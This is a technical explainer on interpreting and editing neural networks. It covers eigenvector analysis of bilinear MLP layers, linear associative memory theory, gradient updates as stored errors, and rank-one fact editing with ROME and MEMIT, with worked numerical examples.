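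The smallest interesting case has g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), so the coefficient is x₁x₂. S then has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are +½ along (1, 1)/√2 and −½ along (1, −1)/√2, which gives

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| Input | First term | Second term | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
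| (2, −3) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

The neuron's output is positive when the two numbers have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If either number is zero, the terms cancel and the output is zero. For non-negative inputs, the neuron therefore works like an AND gate.

Every bilinear neuron has this structure. If g and u have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 along g + u and −(1 − c)/2 along g − u, and all the others are zero. When g and u are the same, the negative eigenvalue becomes zero and the coefficient is (g · x)², which can't be negative.

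With biases b and c, the coefficient becomes (g · x + b)(u · x + c). This contains the linear terms c(g · x) and b(u · x), so x and −x no longer have to give the same coefficient. Appending a constant 1 to the input makes the coefficient a quadratic form again, now in the extended input.

### Combining the neurons for one output

Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned the suggestion into a method with three steps:

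1. Choose an output direction t, such as the unembedding's vector for one token.
2. Multiply each neuron's matrix Sᵢ by t · vᵢ, which measures how far the neuron's value points in that direction, and add up the results: Q = Σᵢ (t · vᵢ)Sᵢ.
3. Find the eigenvectors eⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ of Q.

The layer's output in direction t is then

t · FF(x) = xᵀQx = Σⱼ λⱼ(eⱼ · x)²

This decomposition is exact, and it looks like a key-value memory for a single output. Each eⱼ is a key, (eⱼ · x)² is its coefficient, and λⱼ is its value, which is now a single number. There are at most d keys, however many neurons the layer has.

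The keys of Q can differ from those of the individual neurons. Suppose two neurons have the coefficients x₁(x₁ + x₂) and x₂(x₁ + x₂), and both values have a dot product of 1 with t. The first neuron gives more weight to x₁ and the second to x₂. Each neuron's quadratic form has eigenvalues 1.21 and −0.21. But the coefficients sum to (x₁ + x₂)², so Q has a single key along (1, 1)/√2 with an eigenvalue of 2.

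The per-neuron reading requires a large collection of texts to find what activates a neuron, and then a separate analysis of what its value does. With a bilinear layer, the analyst first chooses an output, and the weights determine the relevant input directions, including ones that no text in a particular dataset would reveal. However, the layer no longer has one list of keys, because each output has its own set of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors for one output are at right angles to each other, but those for different outputs can overlap.

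### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, they used the output vector of each digit as t. Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly match features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right.

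Keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, which is less surprising given that even a linear model does well on MNIST. The stability of the keys across training runs is more informative. The top eigenvectors from separate runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas most of the transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined had no close match in a second run.

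Eigenvectors can also expose overfitting. In models trained without added noise, they were concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the model or training anything, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that make the model misclassify a digit as a 3. Adding an eigenvector itself would also activate overlapping eigenvectors, so the researchers calculated a pattern that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set of ten. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, so the model uses the eigenvector directions.

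Another test used a task whose correct rule was known in advance. The classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with black and white reversed. Its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was enough to do the task. The task suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product is the same for a pattern and its negative. It comes from a public interpretability challenge whose original network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues had to train their own bilinear version.

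When no output direction is an obvious choice, a singular value decomposition of all the layer's weights can provide one. On MNIST, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5.

### Negation and other features in language models

Unembedding vectors are less suitable for the middle layers of a language model, because later layers process the output further. Pearce and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders as output directions. Unlike unembedding vectors, these features require text, since an autoencoder learns them from a model's activations on a dataset. Once a feature is chosen, its keys can be computed from the weights alone.

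Their main example comes from a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The weights show that it requires both a negation and an expectation of a negative word such as "bad". Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An expectation of a negative word activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strengthens the positive contribution. The geometry is almost the same as in the x₁x₂ example, with sentiment and negation as the two numbers.

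The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many features in this model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and with two it was above 0.75 for most features.

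These figures cover only the inputs on which a feature was active. A good key must also respond weakly to all other inputs, and the correlations were generally lower for inactive features. The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two autoencoders with similar reconstruction errors can therefore lead to very different conclusions about how many keys an output needs. Even when an output needs few keys, each key may not have a single meaning. Pearce and colleagues suspect that forcing the eigenvectors to be orthogonal makes them harder to interpret when many of them matter.

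### What a bilinear model costs

If bilinear layers were much worse at predicting text, few developers would accept them for the sake of interpretability. In small models, the difference is slight. Pearce and colleagues compared versions of a TinyStories model with about 30 million parameters:

| Training | Loss, bilinear | Loss, SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.336 |

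SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss, but each step took longer, so the advantage almost vanished when both models trained for the same amount of time.

Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on web text and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of data to reach a loss of 3.0. Models that also replaced the softmax in attention with products, which extends the algebra to the whole network, needed about 4% more data. At a smaller size, these fully converted models did much worse than ordinary ones. Riggs suspects that the larger gap at that size comes from training settings tuned for ordinary models, rather than from a real improvement with scale.

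It is unknown how much performance bilinear layers lose at the size of current frontier models, and the widely used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all keep a nonlinearity in the gate.

### How far SwiGLU is from bilinear

The eigenvectors would be more useful if they also described existing gated models. Swish splits exactly into two parts:

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2)

A SwiGLU neuron is therefore half a bilinear neuron plus a correction. When the gate score is large and positive, the correction roughly equals the bilinear half, and together they make about one full bilinear neuron. When the gate score is very negative, the two nearly cancel, so the gate could not close without the correction. In the x₁x₂ example, the bilinear neuron gives the inputs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) the same coefficient, 6, but applying Swish to the gate score changes the coefficients to 5.28 and 0.72.

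*Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) calls the layer piecewise quadratic when its gate uses ReLU. As long as the same gates stay open, the layer behaves like a bilinear layer containing only the neurons they gate. One could calculate eigenvectors for each set of open gates, but the set changes with the input, so the keys would too.

Pearce and colleagues instead tried converting an existing model, TinyLlama, which uses SwiGLU and has 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually changed Swish into a linear function over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model on another 280 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same amount of ordinary further training, or about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. But conversion changes the weights, so the eigenvectors would describe the new model and not necessarily the original TinyLlama.

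Another option is to leave the model unchanged and approximate its layers with quadratics. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best quadratic approximation to an ordinary or gated layer, assuming its inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, the approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. The full calculation was too large even for this network, whose 784 input pixels form over 300,000 pairs, so they started from a simplified version and refined it on samples. Higher-degree polynomials would be impractical to compute for large layers, so the method offers few alternatives if a quadratic fits a language model's layer poorly.

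As a compromise, Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed a gate that gives equal and opposite outputs for opposite scores and rises more and more slowly as the score grows. The top eigenvectors of their image classifiers were very similar to those of bilinear classifiers, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 for the most important. In small TinyStories models, perplexity was 7.63 with the new gate, 7.73 with SwiGLU and 7.80 with a bilinear layer. These differences are small, and with a nonlinear gate the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the layer's output exactly, which was their main advantage.

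### Several layers at once

A key is still a direction in its own layer's input, which earlier layers have computed. A stack of bilinear layers is still a polynomial in the network's inputs, but three layers already produce products of up to eight inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find the important directions in such a stack without writing out all these products. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, removing about 70% of the dimensions between layers did not reduce accuracy. Its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network.

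The first two layers mostly added their inputs rather than multiplying them, since about 90% of their weight, by norm, was on products with the constant 1. Analysing layers separately can miss this kind of simplicity. At one point in the network, an ordinary singular value decomposition suggested about 100 effective dimensions, while the method for the whole stack found 13.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the same algebra to compare entire networks from their weights. They trained a bilinear digit classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing its outputs with the original model's on normal images did not reveal the change, but comparing the weights revealed it and traced it to the output for 9. A search through the texts or images that most activate a neuron could find such a trigger only if the dataset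 contained it.

This research is still at an early stage. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, counts only three substantive works on interpretability. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues studied a language model with just two layers, so the best evidence for quadratic keys in language models is still the autoencoder features that Pearce and colleagues tested, one layer at a time.

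## How a matrix stores pairs of vectors

In the per-layer reading, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer is a linear associative memory whose keys are whole vectors of hidden activations. This kind of memory is much older than the transformer. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) and *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) both describe a matrix that stores many pairs of vectors in the same entries.

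### Recall without addresses

Kohonen wanted a memory that could be searched by content, so that part of a record would retrieve the rest, and that would keep working if some of its elements failed. People usually associated these properties with holograms, and Kohonen showed that a matrix of numbers has them too. The closest forerunner was Karl Steinbuch's Lernmatrix, a hardware design from 1961. The Gradient's *Don’t Forget About Associative Memories* describes it as using ferromagnetic circuits to strengthen connections between associated bits. Kohonen's matrix adds up products of signals instead.

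In Anderson's model of memory in the brain, one group of neurons projects to another, and a memory trace is a pattern of activity across a whole group. When a pattern in the first group occurs together with a pattern in the second, each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. Together, these changes associate the two patterns. Anderson called this an interactive memory because all the traces share the same connections and interfere with one another.

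### Storage as a sum of outer products

The outer product of a value v and a key k, written vkᵀ, is a matrix that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. Anderson's rule adds such a matrix to the connections for each pair. After n pairs, the matrix is

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To recall a value, one multiplies W by its key. Since kᵢᵀkⱼ is the dot product of two keys, the result is

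Wkⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ)vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ, summing over all i other than j

The first term is the correct value times the squared length of its key. If every key has length 1 and all the keys are at right angles to each other, the other terms are zero and recall is exact. If the keys are not at right angles, the sum also includes cross-talk, which is every other value scaled by the overlap between its key and the query.

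For example, suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and their values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. The sum of the two outer products has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the first key gives (1, 0.6), which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the other value.

Different lists of pairs can produce the same matrix. Storing (1, 0.6) under the key (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) under (0, 1) would also have produced this matrix. This second list is the per-neuron reading, with one pair for each column. Irie and colleagues likewise note that one can write a layer as a memory in more than one way. Calling a matrix an associative memory therefore gives the reader little information unless one also specifies the keys.

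Cross-talk from many unrelated keys partly cancels, because some of the overlaps are positive and others negative. Anderson calculated that if each neuron receives connections from M others and the memory holds K other pairs, the noise in a recalled pattern has K/M times the power of the pattern. With 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 other pairs produce noise with a tenth of the pattern's power, and 1,000 produce noise with equal power. Judging whether a pattern is familiar is easier than recalling its partner, because the judgement combines evidence from all the neurons in the group.

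The matrix can also work without many of its entries. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 cells, using 4,000 randomly placed connections of the 19,600 possible between pairs of cells. After the memory had stored two patterns, a key that resembled one of them brought back that pattern with some portions missing.

### Removing the cross-talk

Cross-talk between two keys is avoidable even if they overlap. Let K now be the matrix with the stored keys as its columns (rather than the first-layer weights), and V the matrix with the values as its columns. The sum of outer products is then VKᵀ, and applying it to all the keys at once gives V(KᵀK). The factor KᵀK is a table of the dot products between keys. In the example its rows are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), and the 0.6 is the cross-talk. Multiplying by the inverse of this table removes it:

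W = V(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, so that WK = V

For the two example pairs, this matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it recalls both values exactly. The first row has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, and the second row does the reverse.

This makes recall more sensitive to errors in the query. Each row now has length 1.25 instead of 1, so a small error in the query can change a number in the output by up to 1.25 times the size of the error. If the keys had a dot product of 0.96, the rows would have a length of about 3.6.

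The inverse exists only if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, written with Matti Ruohonen, Kohonen (1973) gave a solution that covers every case. It minimises the total squared error, Σ|vᵢ − Wkᵢ|². Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (V − WK)Kᵀ = 0, or

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

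This is the normal equation. If the keys span all the available dimensions, KKᵀ has an inverse and W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹. The general solution is

W = VK⁺

where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, which exists for every matrix. For independent keys, VK⁺ is the matrix that recalls everything exactly.

Kohonen and Ruohonen pointed out that the same formula gives the linear regression of the values on the keys. An optimal linear memory is therefore mathematically the same as a fitted linear regression.

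### More keys than dimensions

If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be linearly independent. Adding a third key, (0.6, −0.8), to the example makes the keys dependent, because it equals 1.2 times the first key minus the second. Any matrix that recalls the first two values exactly must therefore return (1.2, −1) for the third key. If the third value is anything else, such as (1, 0), no matrix can recall all three exactly, and the least-squares solution spreads the error over them.

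| Key | Correct value | Sum of outer products | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.60, 0.60) | (0.93, 0.35) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 1.00) | (0.06, 0.71) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (1.60, −0.28) | (1.06, −0.29) |

The least-squares matrix no longer returns any of the values exactly, but the larger number in each output is still in the correct position. That would be enough if the memory only had to choose between two answers. Theorems about the capacity of such memories often use this weaker requirement.

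Feed-forward layers have far more keys than dimensions. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, each key is a vector of 4,096 hidden activations, and the training text produces over 100 million of these vectors. The second matrix can't return an arbitrary value for each key, so at best it can approximate the values or use regularities among them.

### Training stores errors

Language models don't receive a list of keys and values to store, but gradient descent adds outer products to their weights anyway. Irie and colleagues showed this for any linear layer y = Wx, extending a result from 1964 about simple classifiers. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is the outer product of the gradient with respect to y and the input x. Each training input therefore adds a matrix exᵀ, where the error signal e is the gradient with respect to y times minus the learning rate. If W₀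 is the matrix before training, then after T inputs

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x)eₜ

The trained layer is thus exactly its initial weights plus a memory whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the error signals. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes linear layers as effectively memorising the errors they have made.

These errors can be quite different from the correct answers. Suppose a layer starts with W₀ = 0 and learns the original two pairs by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1. The error signal is v − Wk.

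| Step | Key | Output before the step | Correct value | Stored error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.36, −0.6) |

Only the first stored vector is an answer, because the matrix was empty when it was added. The second contains −0.6 to cancel cross-talk from the first pair, and the third corrects the error introduced by the second step. If the two pairs keep alternating, W approaches the least-squares matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The answers are then in the sum of many corrections, and most of the stored vectors contain neither answer.

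This error-correcting procedure is called the delta rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes recent sequence models, such as DeltaNet, that apply the rule while reading a text, using a matrix as short-term memory. The paper contrasts the delta rule with simply adding outer products, which amounts to a gradient step on the loss −vᵀWk. That loss has no minimum, so storing the same pair repeatedly makes the recalled value larger each time. The delta rule instead stops changing W once recall is correct.

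In language models, the errors are related to the answers. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derived the signal that reaches the last feed-forward layer, leaving out normalisation. Suppose the correct next token is "Seattle", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and gives "Portland" 0.6. Apart from the learning rate, the stored value is then 0.9 times the unembedding vector for "Seattle", minus 0.6 times the vector for "Portland", minus the vectors for all other tokens, each multiplied by its token's probability. If the model already predicts "Seattle" with near certainty, the stored value is close to zero, so what a sentence adds to the memory depends on the model's errors at that point in training.

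Earlier layers receive a version of this signal that has passed back through the later blocks. In GPT-2 XL, Katz and colleagues found that the update at the last token of a prompt still favoured the correct answer in most layers. They then skipped the error calculation and added the outer product of the layer's input and the new answer's vector to the layer's weight matrix. This changed the model's answer to the original prompt about as reliably as leading editing methods, but worked less well on paraphrases than the best of those methods.

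The result of Irie and colleagues is weak evidence about where a model stores facts, because it holds for every linear layer trained by gradient descent, including those in attention, and would hold even if the training labels were random. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Katz and colleagues note that optimisers such as Adam, which is widely used for language models, rescale the gradient matrix, so the updates no longer have exactly the form the result assumes.

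Irie and colleagues say that nothing is "forgotten" in such a memory, but an entry may not remain retrievable. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Every entry from the digit training was still part of the sum, and subtracting the later entries would have restored the old network. But a digit also matched many keys from the clothing images, and the errors stored with those keys interfered. In one case, the network misclassified a 1 as a 3, apparently because the image activated entries for dresses, which had the label 3.

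They also looked at which training inputs best matched a new input in a small recurrent language model. For a passage about a warship that begins "Her principal", the best matches came from articles about other warships, at words such as "main" and "secondary". The matches are plausible, but they show only which keys are active. The effect on the output also depends on the errors stored under those keys.

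More recent work often makes the simpler assumption that each outer product in the sum is a fact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, used this assumption to explain why the optimiser Muon trains language models faster than Adam. Frequent facts dominate an ordinary update, but Muon gives all the independent directions in an update equal strength, which should help with rare facts. On a knowledge test with both frequent and rare items, Muon did better than Adam on the rare ones.

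They also trained a 160-million-parameter model several times, varying which matrices used Muon and which used Adam. The loss was 3.92 with Adam alone and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and attention's value and output matrices, which they regard as the model's associative memories, gave 3.59. Using it only for attention's query and key matrices gave 3.89. These results fit their explanation, but they don't show that the second feed-forward matrix in particular is the memory. In a gated version of the model, applying Muon to any one of the three feed-forward matrices gave almost the same loss, between 3.78 and 3.79.

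### Rewriting image generators

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, revived the least-squares memory as a way to edit trained networks. The networks were generators that turn random numbers into pictures of churches, faces, horses or kitchens. They consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. In one such layer, the key is the list of 512 numbers at a single position, and the value is a patch of 3 × 3 positions with 256 numbers each. The layer's weights form a matrix that maps the 512 numbers of a key to the 2,304 numbers of its value.

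Bau and colleagues assumed that training had produced roughly the least-squares matrix W = VK⁺ for the generator's usual keys. To assign a new value to a key k*, they looked for the matrix that returns the new value exactly and otherwise keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. The solution is a rank-one update:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The vector Λ determines what the edit writes. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that are common among the existing keys, which limits side effects. Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues found Λ by optimisation instead of solving for it directly. Meng and colleagues later used a constrained update of the same form on language models.

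A user specifies an edit by copying an object from one generated image and pasting it into another, then marking a few similar places to show where the change should apply. For example, after a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked the heads of four others, the generator put hats on horses in many poses, although its training images contained no horses with hats.

The table compares this method with two less constrained ones. The percentages are the share of dome pixels that changed as intended or the share of faces that smile. The second number in each cell measures unwanted change in the rest of the image, so lower is better.

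| Edit | Restricted directions in one layer | Any change to one layer | Any change to all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domes become spires | 92%, 0.02 | 81%, 0.29 | 41%, 0.36 |
| Domes become trees | 49%, 0.03 | 41%, 0.45 | 10%, 0.31 |
| Faces smile | 84%, 0.04 | 91%, 0.30 | 86%, 0.40 |

The restricted edits had far smaller side effects in all three cases. They were also the most effective for domes, though the edit for spires used ten directions rather than one. The gain for smiles was modest because 78% of faces smiled before the edit.

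Another experiment compared a rank-one edit with switching off individual units. Out of 1,000 generated church pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most closely linked to watermarks removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left four and distorted other parts of the images. The rank-one edit removed every watermark with few other changes. This suggests that a direction across many units can be a better target than the units themselves, as the per-layer reading would predict. However, Bau and colleagues optimised the rank-one edit to remove a watermark, whereas they only set the units to zero.

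A rank-one edit to one layer could also change a relationship between distant objects. In a generator of kitchen scenes, adding windows normally makes reflections appear on tables. After the edit, adding windows made the reflections weaker instead.

These edits show that similar parts of different images have similar keys, since a change based on a few examples carried over to many new images. They don't show that the matrix stored the original rule as a separate entry, because the update formula works however the original weights arose. The memory view also suits some layers better than others. Bau and colleagues generated small patches without their surroundings and checked whether they resembled the same patches in complete images. In StyleGANv2, which they used for churches and faces, the patches matched best in layers 6 to 11. In the other layers, a patch's content depended more on its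 neighbours, so treating each position as a separate query was less appropriate.

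## Rank-one editing as a test of the memory model

If a feed-forward layer's second matrix is a linear associative memory, it should be possible to change a fact in a language model by giving one key a new value, as Bau and colleagues did to change image generators. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The method works well, but researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from its success about where the model stored the fact before the edit.

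### Choosing the key and the value

To make GPT-2 XL complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", ROME edits the second feed-forward matrix in layer 18 of 48. Meng and colleagues chose this layer by causal tracing, in which they corrupted the subject's name and then restored activations to find which ones brought back the correct answer.

The key is the list of 6,400 hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle". These depend partly on the preceding text, so ROME averages them over 20 different short texts placed before the name.

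ROME finds the value by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when that vector replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and doesn't change any weights.

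When a prompt starts with "The Space Needle", the model computes the key before it processes the question. The key is therefore the same for questions about the tower's location, height and architect, so the value has to encode the answers to all of them.

### Deriving the update

Let K and V contain the keys and values already in the memory, and let k be the key to edit and v its new value. Meng and colleagues assume that training produced the least-squares matrix, so W satisfies the normal equation, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Like Bau and colleagues, they choose the edited matrix W_new to minimise ‖W_new K − V‖² under the condition that W_new k = v. The Lagrangian is

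L = ½‖W_new K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W_new k − v)

where the vector Λ contains one multiplier for each number in v. Setting the derivative with respect to W_new to zero gives

W_new KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the normal equation removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves (W_new − W)C = Λkᵀ, and if C has an inverse,

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W_new k = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The keys stored during training are unknown, but the formula needs only C, which measures how strongly each pair of hidden units tends to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from the hidden activations at 100,000 token positions in random Wikipedia articles, including ordinary words as well as names. The sample gives an average of kkᵀ instead of a sum, but multiplying C by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

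The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every side effect is therefore a scaled copy of the change the edit makes to its target, and the fraction on the right is the scaling factor for q.

### The edit in the two-pair memory

The two-pair memory from the previous section has the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a least-squares matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Suppose we want to change the first value to (2, 0). C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and for the first key k, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75). Since kᵀC⁻¹k is 1, Λ is the difference between the new and old values, (1, 0). The update adds (1, −0.75) to the first row of the matrix.

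A simpler update would use the key itself instead of C⁻¹k, and add (1, 0) to the first row.

| Query | Before | Update along C⁻¹k | Update along k |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |

Both updates store the new value, but only the one with C⁻¹ leaves the second pair unchanged. With the other, the output for the second key shifts by 60% of the change made for the first, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6.

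The edit is no longer exact once there are more keys than dimensions. If the memory also contains the third pair from the previous section, with key (0.6, −0.8) and value (1, 0), C becomes a diagonal matrix and C⁻¹k points in the same direction as k. The correction then has no effect, and 60% of the change leaks to each of the other keys. The second key, which returned (0.06, 0.71) before the edit, now returns (0.70, 0.50), so the larger number is wrongly in the first position. Multiplying by C⁻¹ still gives the smallest total error on the old pairs, but real layers have far more keys than dimensions, so some leakage is unavoidable.

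### Results on CounterFact

CounterFact, the benchmark on which neuron-level editing barely worked, has 21,919 records. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record tests the edit on two paraphrases and on ten prompts about similar subjects, here other organisations based in Ankara, for which the model's answers should not change. The scores below use the same measures as the neuron-level editing test.

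| Model and method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

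Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to similar subjects or failed on paraphrases, while ROME largely avoided both problems. A single ROME edit lowered GPT-2 XL's score on similar subjects by less than three points from its unedited score of 78.1.

The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Volunteers judged texts from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact than texts from models fine-tuned with small weight changes, but they judged the ROME texts somewhat less fluent.

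CounterFact is lenient in three ways. An edit can count as a success even if the model gives a third answer a higher probability than both the old and the new one. The paraphrases all repeat the subject's name, so they produce almost the same key as the original prompt. No prompt tests whether the edit also changes other facts about the subject.

### Thousands of edits

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a batch version called MEMIT. It doesn't force any new pair to be exact, but minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, the normal equation gives the update

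Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again estimated from Wikipedia text, then multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old pairs get. For a single edit, the update has the same direction as ROME's but is too small to reach the target value. In the two-pair memory with a constant of 1, the first key would return (1.5, 0), halfway between its old value and the target, and the second key would still return (0, 1).

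MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the change to the residual stream after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest, and each layer supplies an equal share of the change still needed. It recomputes the keys after each layer's edit because changing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

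MEMIT performs far better than repeated single edits with ROME. After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions, below the unedited model's 26.4%, and 0.9% on unrelated ones. The memory model predicts this kind of degradation because ROME's estimate of C contains none of the earlier edits, so each new edit can disturb them, and these disturbances accumulate.

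Both methods carry over to gated layers, because they don't depend on how the layer computes its hidden activations. Later experiments with gated Llama and Qwen models confirm this.

### What a successful edit shows

ROME chooses its value vector by searching for one that makes the model give the desired answer. Such a vector can produce "Paris" whether or not layer 18 previously supplied "Seattle", as long as later layers respond to it.

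The formula doesn't test the assumption about training either. If we drop the assumption that W stores pairs and only look for the W_new that maps k to v with the smallest total change in the layer's current outputs, ‖(W_new − W)K‖², we get the same update, so it would be a sensible way to edit even a matrix that had never stored facts.

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, ROME edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects for feed-forward layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layer where its tracing effect is largest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew at nine different layers and measuring how far the probability of the new answer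 rose towards 1. It showed that the agreement between averages doesn't hold for individual facts.

Edit success had almost no relationship to the tracing results. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

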